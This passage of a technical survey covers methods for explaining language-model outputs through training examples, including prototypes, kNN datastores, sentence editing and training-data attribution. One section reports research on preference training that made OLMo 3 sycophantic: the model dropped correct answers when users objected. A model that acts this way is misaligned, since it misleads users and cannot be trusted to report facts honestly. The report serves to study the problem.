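If the story in the training data continued with "glue", ProtoPNet's training would treat "glue" as the label. The cluster cost would pull this context toward a prototype for "glue", and the separation cost would push it away from the prototypes for "help" and "love", which fit just as well. If another story had almost the same sentence but continued with "love", training would pull that context toward "love" and away from "glue". A language model has to give all these words a fair probability, so the two costs would work against its main task.

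Projection onto a single training example has the same problem. One of Ley and colleagues' prototypes completes place names after "San", and the tokens it favors most are "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio", "Jose" and "Bernardino". One of its training contexts is "The Riverwalk in San", which refers to San Antonio. A prototype moved onto that position would represent one city instead of the pattern.

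Researchers can create labels where none exist. Vamshi and Yang sort the actions of their simulated agents into classes, learn one vector for each class, and replace that vector with the nearest training situation. A developer could similarly sort tokens into classes such as "city" or "past-tense verb". The prototypes would explain why the model wrote the name of a city, but not why it wrote "Diego".

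More computing power cannot remove this obstacle for prototypes that belong to a single class, because an open-ended context has no single right continuation. (Some contexts do have one, such as "The capital of Germany is", and the classifier design would work there.) The solution is to let each prototype support many tokens with different strengths. A match is then weaker evidence for any particular token, and a user has to look at the whole list of favored tokens to understand the match.

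### Length

If a model writes an answer of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and 32 prototypes are active at each token, the explanation contains 6,400 activations. Reading it at two seconds per activation would take more than three and a half hours. Ley and colleagues used 32 active prototypes in their largest models but 256 in the smaller ones, which would mean 51,200 activations for an answer of the same length.

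A reader would learn nothing from many of these activations. Ley and Adebayo had a language model label the 16,384 prototypes, and according to those labels, about 35 percent deal with word forms and another 20 percent with grammar. The percentages may be different for activations.

Software could make a long explanation less work to read by hiding weak activations, merging repeated ones, or showing prototypes only for the words a user selects. But users rarely want to know about a particular word.

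### Token, phrase, claim or document

The model selects one token at a time, so an explanation of a token can be exact. A phrase is a better unit for explaining copied wording. Someone who wants to check an answer needs an explanation of its claims, since a single token is neither true nor false. A publisher may ask which documents shaped the whole answer.

The kind of question also affects which part of a training text is worth showing. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores the influence of individual tokens in training texts. In its examples, the influential tokens for a factual query form descriptive segments such as "centered on the city of Rome", while those for a stylistic query are marks of first-person narration.

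Explanations of a claim's individual tokens do not necessarily add up to an explanation of the claim, partly because the token that settles the claim depends on the wording. The last word settles it in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but in "Canberra is the capital of Australia" the first word does, and the rest is then easy to predict. In that second wording, the prototypes active at "Australia" would explain how the sentence continued after "Canberra", but not why the model began with that city. The model could also have made the same claim in many other wordings, and the explanation covers only one of them.

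Examples that support each token in a sentence also may not support the sentence as a whole. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris. Biographies of her are good examples for the first part of the sentence, and thousands of other biographies are good examples of "Paris" after "was born in". Every token has a sensible precedent, but the claim is false because she was born in Warsaw.

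Developers who combine token scores must choose a rule for doing so. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures the effect of one sentence on another by averaging over all pairs of their tokens. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) attributes a statement to a document if the document's contribution passes a threshold for a large enough share of the statement's tokens. Both deal with text in the model's context rather than training data, but the same choice arises for training examples.

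The rule for combining token scores can determine which document gets credit for a claim. In a hypothetical claim of ten tokens, one of which is a date, document A contributes 0.9 to the date and 0.05 to each of the other tokens, while document B contributes 0.2 to every token. Averaging gives A 0.135 and B 0.2, so B ranks higher even though A supplied the date. A rule that requires at least half the tokens to reach a threshold of 0.15 credits only B. A rule that uses each document's highest token score would choose A.

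Averaging over the tokens of a training document also makes influential documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. They tested whether methods that estimate influence could find those documents. In one test, a simple method that averaged over all the tokens of a document found 1 percent of them. When it counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, it found 30 percent. It found all of them when Yu and colleagues also changed the scoring so that tokens the model predicted confidently kept their weight.

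On a benchmark of real facts, however, selecting the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six percentage points in either direction, so the best rule depends on the data. In the tests with invented facts, the model's answers were also single tokens, so the experiments don't show how to combine scores across a whole claim. Ley and colleagues also list this problem as unsolved for PRISM.

Explanations of individual tokens cannot, even in principle, be combined into an explanation of a claim, because the model never selects a claim in a single step. Retraining the model without a document would still show whether that document influenced the claim, but for a large model the obstacle is the expense of retraining.

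### What a good example would be

The bird classifier can explain every answer by showing a similar bird. Generated text has more varied causes, and some are spread over so many training texts that no single text explains the output well.

The simplest case is verbatim recall. If a model reproduces a poem or a software license, the best example is the original passage. It probably influenced the output, and a reader can compare the two word for word. Finding it is difficult only because searching the training data takes a lot of computation.

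A fact that appears in many documents is harder to trace. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents stating each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 90 to under 10 percent. For EK-FAC, another standard method for estimating influence, it fell from 70 to 45 percent. Several methods found nearly all the documents after the changes described above, so much of this decline came from the scoring.

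Even a perfect method would assign little influence to each of the 50 documents, because the other 49 would teach the model the same fact. The most useful explanation would be one clear and trustworthy statement of the fact, along with how many other documents repeat it and whether they are independent. Independence matters because fifty separate reports are much better evidence than fifty copies of one press release.

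The examples relevant to a grammatical pattern may not even contain that pattern. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small models on 100 million words of English and tested them on phrases like "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural. A model passed an item if it preferred the correct phrase to all four incorrect versions, which would happen by chance 6.25 percent of the time. The models passed about 70 percent of the items. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 instances of the pattern they had detected and trained new models, which still passed 47 percent.

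The new models had apparently learned from related patterns. When Misra and Mahowald also removed sentences that treat a measurement as singular, such as "a few days is all we need", the unseen phrases became 36.5 percent less likely on average. Removing related patterns does not always have this effect. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found that small models learned the form of the "let alone" construction without related patterns, but not its meaning.

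These models are tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiments on a large one would require retraining it for every removal. The experiments still show that a model can learn a rule from many sentences, none of which follows it exactly. A good explanation would then be a few sentences with related patterns, shown next to an incorrect version. Most readers will not need such an explanation, so this theoretical obstacle does little harm.

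It matters more when the model reaches a conclusion that no document contains. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a consistent way to describe its points by triplets of complex numbers. Mathematicians had looked for one since 1947. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, notes that an influential 1996 paper asserted that no such structure could exist. A search for documents about this question would therefore turn up a prominent paper that contradicts Claude's answer.

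In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *Shtetl-Optimized*). She also called its citations "often irrelevant and confusing", so the list of earlier work was little help even to an expert.

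For such a result, a better example might be an earlier problem solved by a similar method. Some case-based reasoning works this way, replaying an old method under new conditions. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) offers some indirect support. Models improved more on reasoning tasks when their prompts included procedural knowledge, such as how to break a problem down, than when they included facts. But the texts that help a model when included in its prompt may differ from those that influenced it in training.

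No training document can support a conclusion that none of them states or implies, so this obstacle is also one of principle. Readers can still judge both of these results in other ways, such as by using software that checks formal proofs.

### Causes added by later training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people prefer. One common method uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. What the model learns this way may not resemble anything in the answers.

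Blank, Ying and colleagues studied this in OLMo 3, whose training data is public (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked the model factual questions and, when it answered correctly, had the user object with replies such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

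The model learned to give in to users because of which models had written its training answers. None of the about 260,000 training pairs openly taught it to do so, and only 11 involved a factual correction by the user, typically a request for facts that the model had left out. But in almost half the pairs, a large model wrote the answer labeled better and a small model wrote the one labeled worse, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate was 0.6 percent.

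They then tried to find the responsible pairs with a method that compares each pair with the change in the model's internal activity. Removing the 60,000 best-matching pairs hardly reduced the behavior, but about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. A stronger search method might do better, but these results suggest the cause is a slight tendency across the whole dataset. An accurate explanation would have to describe that tendency, because a reader looking at any one pair would see two ordinary answers.

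A reward can also shape a model's style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of those mentioning goblins. The reward for a nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit also spread to answers generated without the personality.

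A good explanation of the model's habit of mentioning goblins would be two answers to the same prompt, one with a goblin and one without, together with their scores. OpenAI found the cause through comparisons of this kind. A book about goblins would be a poor explanation. Explanation by example is therefore still possible here, but the example has to include the reward as well as the text.

Even when particular texts did cause a behavior, they can be hard to identify. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and learns from the score each one receives. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a small model extra reward early in training for answers containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", so that it would learn to reply with this word to the prompt "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behavior by 15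 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other answers had no effect.

Nautiyal then tested whether a standard attribution method could pick out the answers that contained the word. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs with the same settings. With a new sample of answers from the second run's model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The few tokens that made up the word carried a consistent signal in all three runs, but the scores for whole answers did not preserve it. The logs had not kept the text of the original answers, so Nautiyal had to use new ones. These are practical problems, since keeping the text would make such examples available and better methods may be able to find them.

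### What happens before the output layer

Prototypes at the output layer explain how the model gets from its final hidden state to a token, but not how the backbone produced that hidden state. For many answers, the backbone does most of the computation. Suppose a model reads that a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, and then writes that it arrives at 11:05. A prototype for clock times could explain why "05" is plausible after "11:", but it would not explain why the model wrote "05" rather than "15", because the backbone did the addition.

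The bird classifier has the same gap, but a person can at least compare the two bird heads. Two similar hidden states in a language model may come from texts with no visible resemblance. Similarity between hidden states is also an unreliable guide to where the model learned a fact. Yu and colleagues tested a method that compares the final-layer vectors of the question and of each training document, and it did poorly in every setting. But the method used only the last position of each document, so comparing the question with every position might work better.

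This limit is inherent in any design that has prototypes only at the output. Ley and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest adding prototypes inside the backbone in future models, so that a user could trace which earlier prototypes activated the later ones. That would take new research and make the explanations much longer. With 32 active prototypes at each of the 48 layers in their largest model, a 200-token answer would have about 307,000 activations instead of 6,400.

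## Generating text from stored examples

A language model can store training text and look it up as it writes. The stored examples then affect the output directly, and the system can record which ones it used. By contrast, a model may ignore documents in its prompt, and a search of the training data for matches to a finished answer comes too late to affect that answer. In most systems with stored examples, though, much of the output still depends on learned parameters, which also determine which examples count as similar.

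### Editing a stored sentence

Guu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2017), in *Generating Sentences by Editing Prototypes*, built a model that writes a sentence by editing one from its training data. They call the starting sentence a prototype, although it is a training example, not a learned vector. The model picks it at random, draws a random vector that represents a type of edit, and passes both to a neural network called the editor, which writes the new sentence. In one case, the model started from "their food is great, and you can't beat the price" and wrote "you can't beat the service and food here".

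The approach suits restaurant reviews because people keep writing similar ones. In a collection of Yelp reviews, 70 percent of the test sentences were within a Jaccard distance of 0.5 of some training sentence. This distance is one minus the share of distinct words that two sentences have in common. "The food here is not worth the drama" and "The food is not worth the price" share five of their eight distinct words, so their distance is 0.375.

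The probability that the model writes a sentence $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x' \in X} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[p_{\text{edit}}(x \mid x', z)\big]$$

where $X$ is the set of training sentences, $x'$ is a possible starting sentence and $z$ is an edit vector. Training should raise this probability for the sentences in the training data, but computing it exactly is not feasible. The sum runs over every training sentence, and each term is an average over all possible edits, almost none of which would turn $x'$ into $x$.

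Guu and colleagues shortened the sum by keeping only starting sentences within a Jaccard distance of 0.5 of $x$, since the editor would rarely produce $x$ from any other. For the average, they added a second component, the inverse editor, which sees both sentences and proposes edit vectors likely to lead from one to the other. It adds up the word vectors of the inserted words, does the same for the deleted words, joins the two sums and adds noise. Training then raises a lower bound on the probability:

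$$\log p(x \mid x') \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p_{\text{edit}}(x \mid x', z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x', x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the proposed edits. The first term on the right is high if the editor recovers $x$ from these edits. The second term is a penalty that grows as the proposed edits differ more from the random edits the model draws when it generates text. More noise in $q$ lowers the penalty but makes it harder for the editor to recover $x$.

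This model reached a perplexity of 26.9 on the Yelp reviews, compared with 39.0 for an ordinary neural model with the same architecture as the part of the editor that generates text. On the more varied One Billion Word benchmark, it improved perplexity from 55.1 to 48.8, but a simple mixture of two older kinds of model did slightly better, at 47.5. The gains came mainly from test sentences that resembled a training sentence. The ordinary model also contributed a little to the results, because some test sentences had no similar training sentence.

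Most of the improvement came from editing the stored sentences, the kind of adaptation Aamodt and Plaza regard as typical of case-based reasoning. When Guu and colleagues instead combined the ordinary model with one that only repeats training sentences, perplexity on Yelp fell no further than 38.1. Human raters found the edited sentences about as grammatical and plausible as those from the ordinary model at its best setting, and the edited sentences were more varied.

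The starting sentence clearly influences the output, since the editor reads it and builds on it. But the model picks it at random, so it can explain the new sentence's wording but gives no reason to believe what that sentence claims. Guu and colleagues point out that in a dialogue system, the user's question could guide the choice. Even then, a similar sentence may have a different meaning. They had people compare 250 pairs of sentences with similar wording. In 84 percent of the pairs the meanings were at least roughly equivalent, but in 7.2 percent one sentence negated the other or had a different topic.

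### How many sentences are enough

Searching millions of sentences is slow, and many of them are nearly interchangeable. "I ordered a burger with fries" could be the starting point for almost any sentence about ordering two dishes. He, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Neubig (2020), in *Learning Sparse Prototypes for Text Generation*, therefore built a model that learns which sentences make good starting points. During training, each candidate sentence $k$ has a score

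$$c_k = \alpha + \sum_n q(t_n = k \mid x_n)$$

where $q$ is the probability, according to a learned retriever, that training sentence $x_n$ started from candidate $k$. Apart from the constant $\alpha$, the score is the expected number of training sentences that the candidate stands for. A small $\alpha$ favors a few heavily used candidates. After training, He and colleagues kept the highest-scoring candidates that together accounted for 90 percent of the total.

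The retriever is difficult to train because it chooses among whole sentences, and training can't adjust that choice in small steps. He and colleagues had it sample ten candidates at a time and raised the probability of those that led to better reconstructions. They also had to prevent it from choosing the same candidates for every input. Because memory was limited, they drew the candidates for the largest collection, which had 17 million sentences, from a random sample of 100,000.

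On that collection, about 2,000 starting sentences were enough for a perplexity of 30.2, compared with 34.2 for an ordinary neural model. The system processed 108 sentences per second, while Guu and colleagues' program processed one every ten seconds. Learning the set of starting sentences also worked better than choosing it in advance. On a collection of image captions, He and colleagues grouped the training sentences into 778 clusters and gave the older editor the most central sentence from each. The older editor had a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 18.6 for their own model with the same number of sentences.

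The next table gives more of their results on the captions. BLEU measures the overlap in wording between a caption and its most likely starting sentence. A randomly chosen starting sentence scores 10.9.

| Starting sentences kept | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 20.0 | – |
| 25 | 18.9 | 13.2 |
| 778 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| 16,000 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| 22,000 | 19.2 | 22.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 25 sentences, which resembled the captions only a little more than random sentences did. With 22,000 sentences, a user would see a more similar example, but the model predicted the captions slightly less well, so the examples that most help the editor are evidently not the ones that best explain its output to a reader.

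A smaller set also preserves grammar better than content. When He and colleagues reduced the set for a medium-sized collection of reviews from 31,000 to 1,500 sentences, the reviews shared 31 percent fewer nouns with their starting sentences, but only 11.5 percent fewer determiners, such as "the". For a review praising the best corned beef hash its writer had ever had, the starting sentence from the larger set was also about corned beef hash, while the one from the smaller set was about chicken satay. The satay sentence can explain the phrases "the best" and "I've ever had", but the model has to add the corned beef hash when it edits the sentence.

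The most obvious later use of this method is to control text rather than explain it. *CEV-LM* (2024) adopts the same framework because an edit vector can represent a desired change in an attribute of a sentence.

### Looking up similar contexts

An explanation can be more exact if the model looks up examples for every token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, did this by adding a datastore to a trained language model, without further training. To build the datastore, they ran the model once over a collection of text. At each position, they saved a vector the model computes from the text so far, along with the token that came next. WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, yielded 103 million pairs.

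When the system writes, it computes the same kind of vector for the current text and finds the nearest stored vectors, called neighbors. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 of them. Each neighbor votes for the token that followed it in the stored text, and closer neighbors have more weight:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the current text, $y$ is a possible next token, $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbor $i$, and $v_i$ is the token that followed it. The system then mixes the neighbors' votes with the language model's own prediction:

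$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Take "The capital of Germany is" again, and suppose that the model alone gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.4. The three nearest neighbors lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the stored text, "Berlin" followed the first and third neighbors and "Bonn" followed the second. The neighbors therefore give "Berlin" a probability of about 0.76. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the final probability is

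$$0.25 \times 0.755 + 0.75 \times 0.4 \approx 0.49$$

The neighbors contribute about 0.19 of this, or 39 percent, and the system can identify the passages it came from. The other 61 percent comes from the model's parameters.

On WikiText-103, the best value of $\lambda$ was 0.25, and the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. A datastore can also replace some training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17.

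### How much the neighbors explain

The datastore helps most with rare facts, names and near-duplicate sentences. One test passage, about a rugby tour by a New Zealand team, stops after "Having made a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the actual next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The nearest neighbor, which had almost all the weight, came from a sentence about the same tour and the "lasting impact" of its captain. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the probability of "development" rises to about 0.34, and the neighbors account for 73 percent of that.

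Another test passage describes a singer's first opera role, "Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The neighbor with the most weight came from a sentence about Gustav Mahler, who had brought five new operas, including Bizet's *Carmen*, to a theater. The neighbors account for about 55 percent of the final probability. The Mahler sentence helps a little because it shows that Bizet wrote an opera called *Carmen*, but it doesn't mention the singer, so a reader would need a different source to check when and where she made her debut.

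The neighbors' share varies from token to token, but its average depends only on $\lambda$, because drawing a token from the mixed distribution is equivalent to drawing it from the neighbors with probability $\lambda$ and from the language model otherwise. At $\lambda = 0.25$, about 50 tokens of a 200-token answer would come from the neighbors. $\lambda$ can be set higher when the model is writing about something unfamiliar. Khandelwal and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.65$ worked best when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books using a datastore of books.

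The influence of a stored example is easy to test by deleting it from the datastore and running the model again. In the Berlin example, suppose the closest neighbor is deleted and no other takes its place. The two remaining neighbors then have weights of 0.73 for "Bonn" and 0.27 for "Berlin", and the final probability of "Berlin" falls from 0.49 to 0.37. But if the passage was also in the model's training data, the test measures only part of its influence, because deleting it from the datastore doesn't remove its effect on the model's parameters.

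The distances are a harder problem because a vector from the language model determines which passages count as similar, and the list of neighbors doesn't explain that vector. To test whether simple word matching would work as well, Khandelwal and colleagues mixed the model with an n-gram model, which counts which words followed the last few words in the training text. This improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. The system therefore depends heavily on the network's measure of similarity, which users can't inspect.

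### Why the datastore helps

Surprisingly, the datastore improved predictions even though it contained the same text the model had trained on. To test whether the model just needed a better memory of its training data, Khandelwal and colleagues trained another model until it had memorized that data completely. Mixing this second model's predictions with the original's improved perplexity by just 0.1 points.

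In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) found that much of the benefit of these models doesn't require stored examples. A model's output layer uses the final hidden state, whereas the datastore uses a vector from slightly earlier in the last layer. Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a learned matrix that takes this earlier vector as input. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token, like an ordinary output layer, and stores no text.

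The matrix lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, and the full datastore lowered it to about 19.1. Xu and colleagues estimate that the matrix recovered 55 percent of the datastore's gain, so more than half of it seems to come from using two different vectors for the same context. The neighbors still help cause the output in a system that uses them. But a developer who cares only about accuracy could get much of the benefit from a small matrix, which would provide no examples to show as explanations.

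The rest of the gain seems to depend on a large datastore. Perplexity kept falling almost in a straight line as Xu and colleagues enlarged the datastore to its full size of about 150 million entries, or roughly 300 gigabytes. They tried to compress it by clustering the entries and training the cluster centers further, but that was no better than learning a few vectors per token. PRISM also uses cluster centers, but Ley and colleagues train the model together with its prototypes from the beginning, so it may avoid this problem.

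Xu and colleagues also compared the usual approximate search with exact search. Approximate search gave better perplexity, 19.17 against 19.74, and they suspect that exact search fits the training text too closely. With approximate search, the neighbors shown as an explanation are the ones the system used, but they may not be the most similar passages in the datastore.

### Longer texts

The datastore lowers perplexity on human-written text, but this advantage largely disappears when the model generates its own. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it generate the next 150, with and without a datastore. The datastore had lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but the generated text did not consistently improve on automatic measures.

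Three experienced English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of texts. They preferred the ordinary model 51 percent of the time and the one with the datastore 49 percent. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. Both models made gross mistakes, such as describing a person born in 1584 as still alive in 1742. With so few judgments, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, especially when both texts in a pair were poor.

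Wang and colleagues found that the neighbors made the correct next token more probable in only 42 percent of cases and less probable in the other 58 percent. Perplexity still improved because the gains were large. In the 58 percent, a list of neighbors would show the user examples that had, on balance, made the prediction worse.

The neighbors also became less useful as the text grew longer. Their votes spread over more and more tokens, faster than the model's own predictions did. Wang and colleagues suggest that generated text gradually drifts away from anything in the datastore, so the search finds poorer matches. If so, the later parts of a long answer would have the weakest explanations. Wang and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that neighbors can reinforce earlier mistakes by supplying continuations of text with similar flaws.

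### Reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested datastores on three larger models with seven or eight billion parameters. One datastore held Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and another held mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on text similar to its contents. They also slightly improved results on several tasks that mostly require recognizing patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

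Adding a datastore usually lowered accuracy slightly on questions that require combining facts. With the Wikipedia datastore, Llama 2 answered 38.3 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, down from 41.8 percent, and 12.1 percent of a set of mathematics word problems, down from 14.8 percent. Most of the other losses were under two percentage points, and a few scores rose, so the overall effect was smaller than the paper's title suggests. But the datastore rarely helped, even on questions written from Wikipedia articles.

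The neighbors often match a question's wording but not its meaning. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered "Tesco". With the datastore, it answered "Asda" because one stored passage contained the phrase "Supermarket giant Asda". When asked to count the instruments in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the model alone answered 11. With the datastore, it answered 10, and one of the neighbors came from a textbook question about passwords of length 10.

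To test whether better retrieval would solve the problem, Geng and colleagues built datastores that included the test questions and their answers. Llama 3's accuracy on one set of multi-step questions rose from 25.1 to 49.9 percent, so the model still missed about half of the questions even with the answer among its neighbors. A larger datastore might help with ordinary questions, since the largest one in these experiments held only about 610 million tokens. But it would not combine facts from two passages, because each neighbor separately adds probability to the token that followed it.

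The retrieved neighbors can be irrelevant to the input even when the model's answer is correct. The datastore of mathematics textbooks raised Llama 2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7 to 82.6 percent. Geng and colleagues examined a review that the model wrongly labeled negative without this datastore but labeled correctly with it. The retrieved tokens were positive words, but they came from passages unrelated to the review.

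These neighbors can still help users. Someone who sees that a number came from an exercise about passwords has a good reason to distrust the answer, and might never have guessed the source from the answer alone. The neighbors help most when the mismatch is obvious. The Asda passage is harder to judge because it looks relevant, and a reader has to notice that a "giant" isn't necessarily the largest.

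### Matching words instead of vectors

A system can avoid the unexplained encoder by comparing words directly. Van den Bosch and colleagues built such a system, called olifant, which has no neural network at all (van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, *Memory-based Language Models*, 2025). It stores the sequences of four tokens in its training text, along with the token that followed each one. The distance between the current context $X$ and a stored context $Y$ is

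$$\Delta(X, Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \delta(x_i, y_i)$$

where $\delta$ is 0 if the two tokens at position $i$ are the same and 1 if they differ. The weight $w_i$ reflects how much the token at that position tells about the next one, and the most recent token always has the largest weight. The system finds the stored contexts with the smallest distance and predicts the tokens that followed them.

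For example, suppose the current context is "capital of Germany is" and the system has stored only two contexts: "capital of France is", followed by "Paris", and "capital of Germany was", followed by "Bonn". The last word has a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.2, and each of the others 0.1. The context about France is at a distance of 0.2 because only its third word differs, while the context about Germany is at 0.4 because only its last word differs. The system therefore writes "Paris", and anyone can see that this happened because the tense of the verb had more weight than the name of the country.

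Comparing every stored context would take too long, so olifant arranges the contexts in a tree. The first level branches on the most recent token, the next level on the token before it, and so on. The fastest version follows matching branches until none match, then uses the counts at that point. It also omits branches that would not change the most likely next token, which typically makes the tree about 95 percent smaller. The tree records counts but not sources, so a developer who wants to show the original passages has to search the training text for the matching words.

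Stored examples account for all of olifant's output, and its measure of similarity is simple enough to check by hand, but its predictions are poor. Van den Bosch and colleagues trained it on up to 5 billion tokens and found that accuracy rose by about 4.1 percentage points with every tenfold increase in data. At that rate, a version trained on a trillion tokens would predict 39 percent of tokens correctly. Accuracy rose faster beyond a billion tokens, but the estimate of that faster rate rests on only five measurements.

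*Eco-friendly LLMs*, a master's thesis by one of the system's developers, found that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older families of neural models, were more accurate. *WOPR*, the developers' page on the approach, notes that memory-based models lack attention, which lets a neural model use relevant words from much earlier in the text. Four tokens are too few to hold most questions, so a system like olifant can't take a question into account for long while it writes the answer. Van den Bosch and colleagues tried five tokens and saw hardly any improvement. The largest trained versions already need about 256 gigabytes of memory to run.

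*MeMo* (2025) stores sequences of tokens in layers of matrices built for memorization. The paper presents the design as transparent and editable, but its experiments mainly show that the system can memorize sequences, not that it can write useful text.

### Examples from earlier in the text

Some examples come from the text the model is currently reading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, components of ordinary language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. If "Gila woodpecker" appears in an article and "Gila" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of "woodpecker", in effect retrieving a past case and copying its solution.

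*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) makes this mechanism explicit by adding a hand-built induction head to an n-gram model. The system can then use both counts from its training text and matches in the current text. A later version, described in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), searches for exact matches and for passages that a neural network identifies as similar. It improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models.

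An exact match is easy to understand because the user can see the repeated words. The similar passages again depend on an unexplained encoder, but the user can at least compare them with the current text. All these examples come from the input, so they can explain why the model repeated a name from a document the user supplied, but they can't show where in its training the model learned a fact.

An ordinary language model may also do something close to a nearest-neighbor search inside its backbone. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that two attention layers can score every earlier context by how many positions match the current one and then combine the tokens that followed. The weights depend exponentially on the overlap, much as the weights of neighbors in a datastore depend exponentially on distance. The proof shows only that a network can be built this way, in a simplified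 setting where only a fixed number of recent tokens matter, and not how much of a large model's output comes from such a mechanism.

### Copying phrases

A system that copies whole phrases gives the reader longer pieces to compare with a source. *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that writes by copying words and phrases from a collection of text. The model computes a vector for each phrase in its original context and, at each step, searches for a phrase that fits the text so far. On WikiText-103, its output scored better than that of standard models on both automatic measures and human ratings. Without more training, a larger collection improved the results further, and a collection from another field adapted the model to that field.

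Every copied phrase has a definite source, so nearly all the words in an answer can be traced to stored text, but the sources explain much less of its meaning. For example, a model could falsely claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris using words copied from someone else's biography, and the user would have to read the original context to notice. The model's choice of phrase also depends on learned vectors, so the user can see where a phrase came from but not why the model chose it.

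Ordinary models often make mistakes when copying long passages. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tests this with contracts, literature, code and random sequences. On average, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B reproduced 60 percent of the passages without an error. CopyGen, a method that constrains the model to copy, raised this to 77 percent. After additional training for the task, the model reached 94.7 percent by itself and 96.5 percent with CopyGen, which also made it about twelve times as fast. A reader can check such a quotation word for word, but the model still uses its parameters to choose the passage, and it may choose the wrong one.

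## Tracing an ordinary model's output to its training data

Most language models have neither a datastore nor prototypes, so explaining their output by examples requires tracing it back to the text they learned from. Researchers call this training data attribution. Some methods use the model's parameters to estimate which training examples made an output more likely. Others search the training data for text that matches the output. Both leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce the quality of its writing.

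### The output layer as a sum over training examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that, under certain conditions, an ordinary network's logits are a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. The network then resembles a case-based system, even though it wasn't designed as one. Training must include a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the size of the output matrix $W$ and reach a stationary point, where the slope of the penalized loss is zero.

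The proof is short. If $L_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples, the slope with respect to $W$ is zero when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W} + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Solving for $W$ gives a sum with one term per training example. Multiplying that sum by the hidden state $h$ of a new input gives the logits:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(h_i \cdot h), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \ell_i}$$

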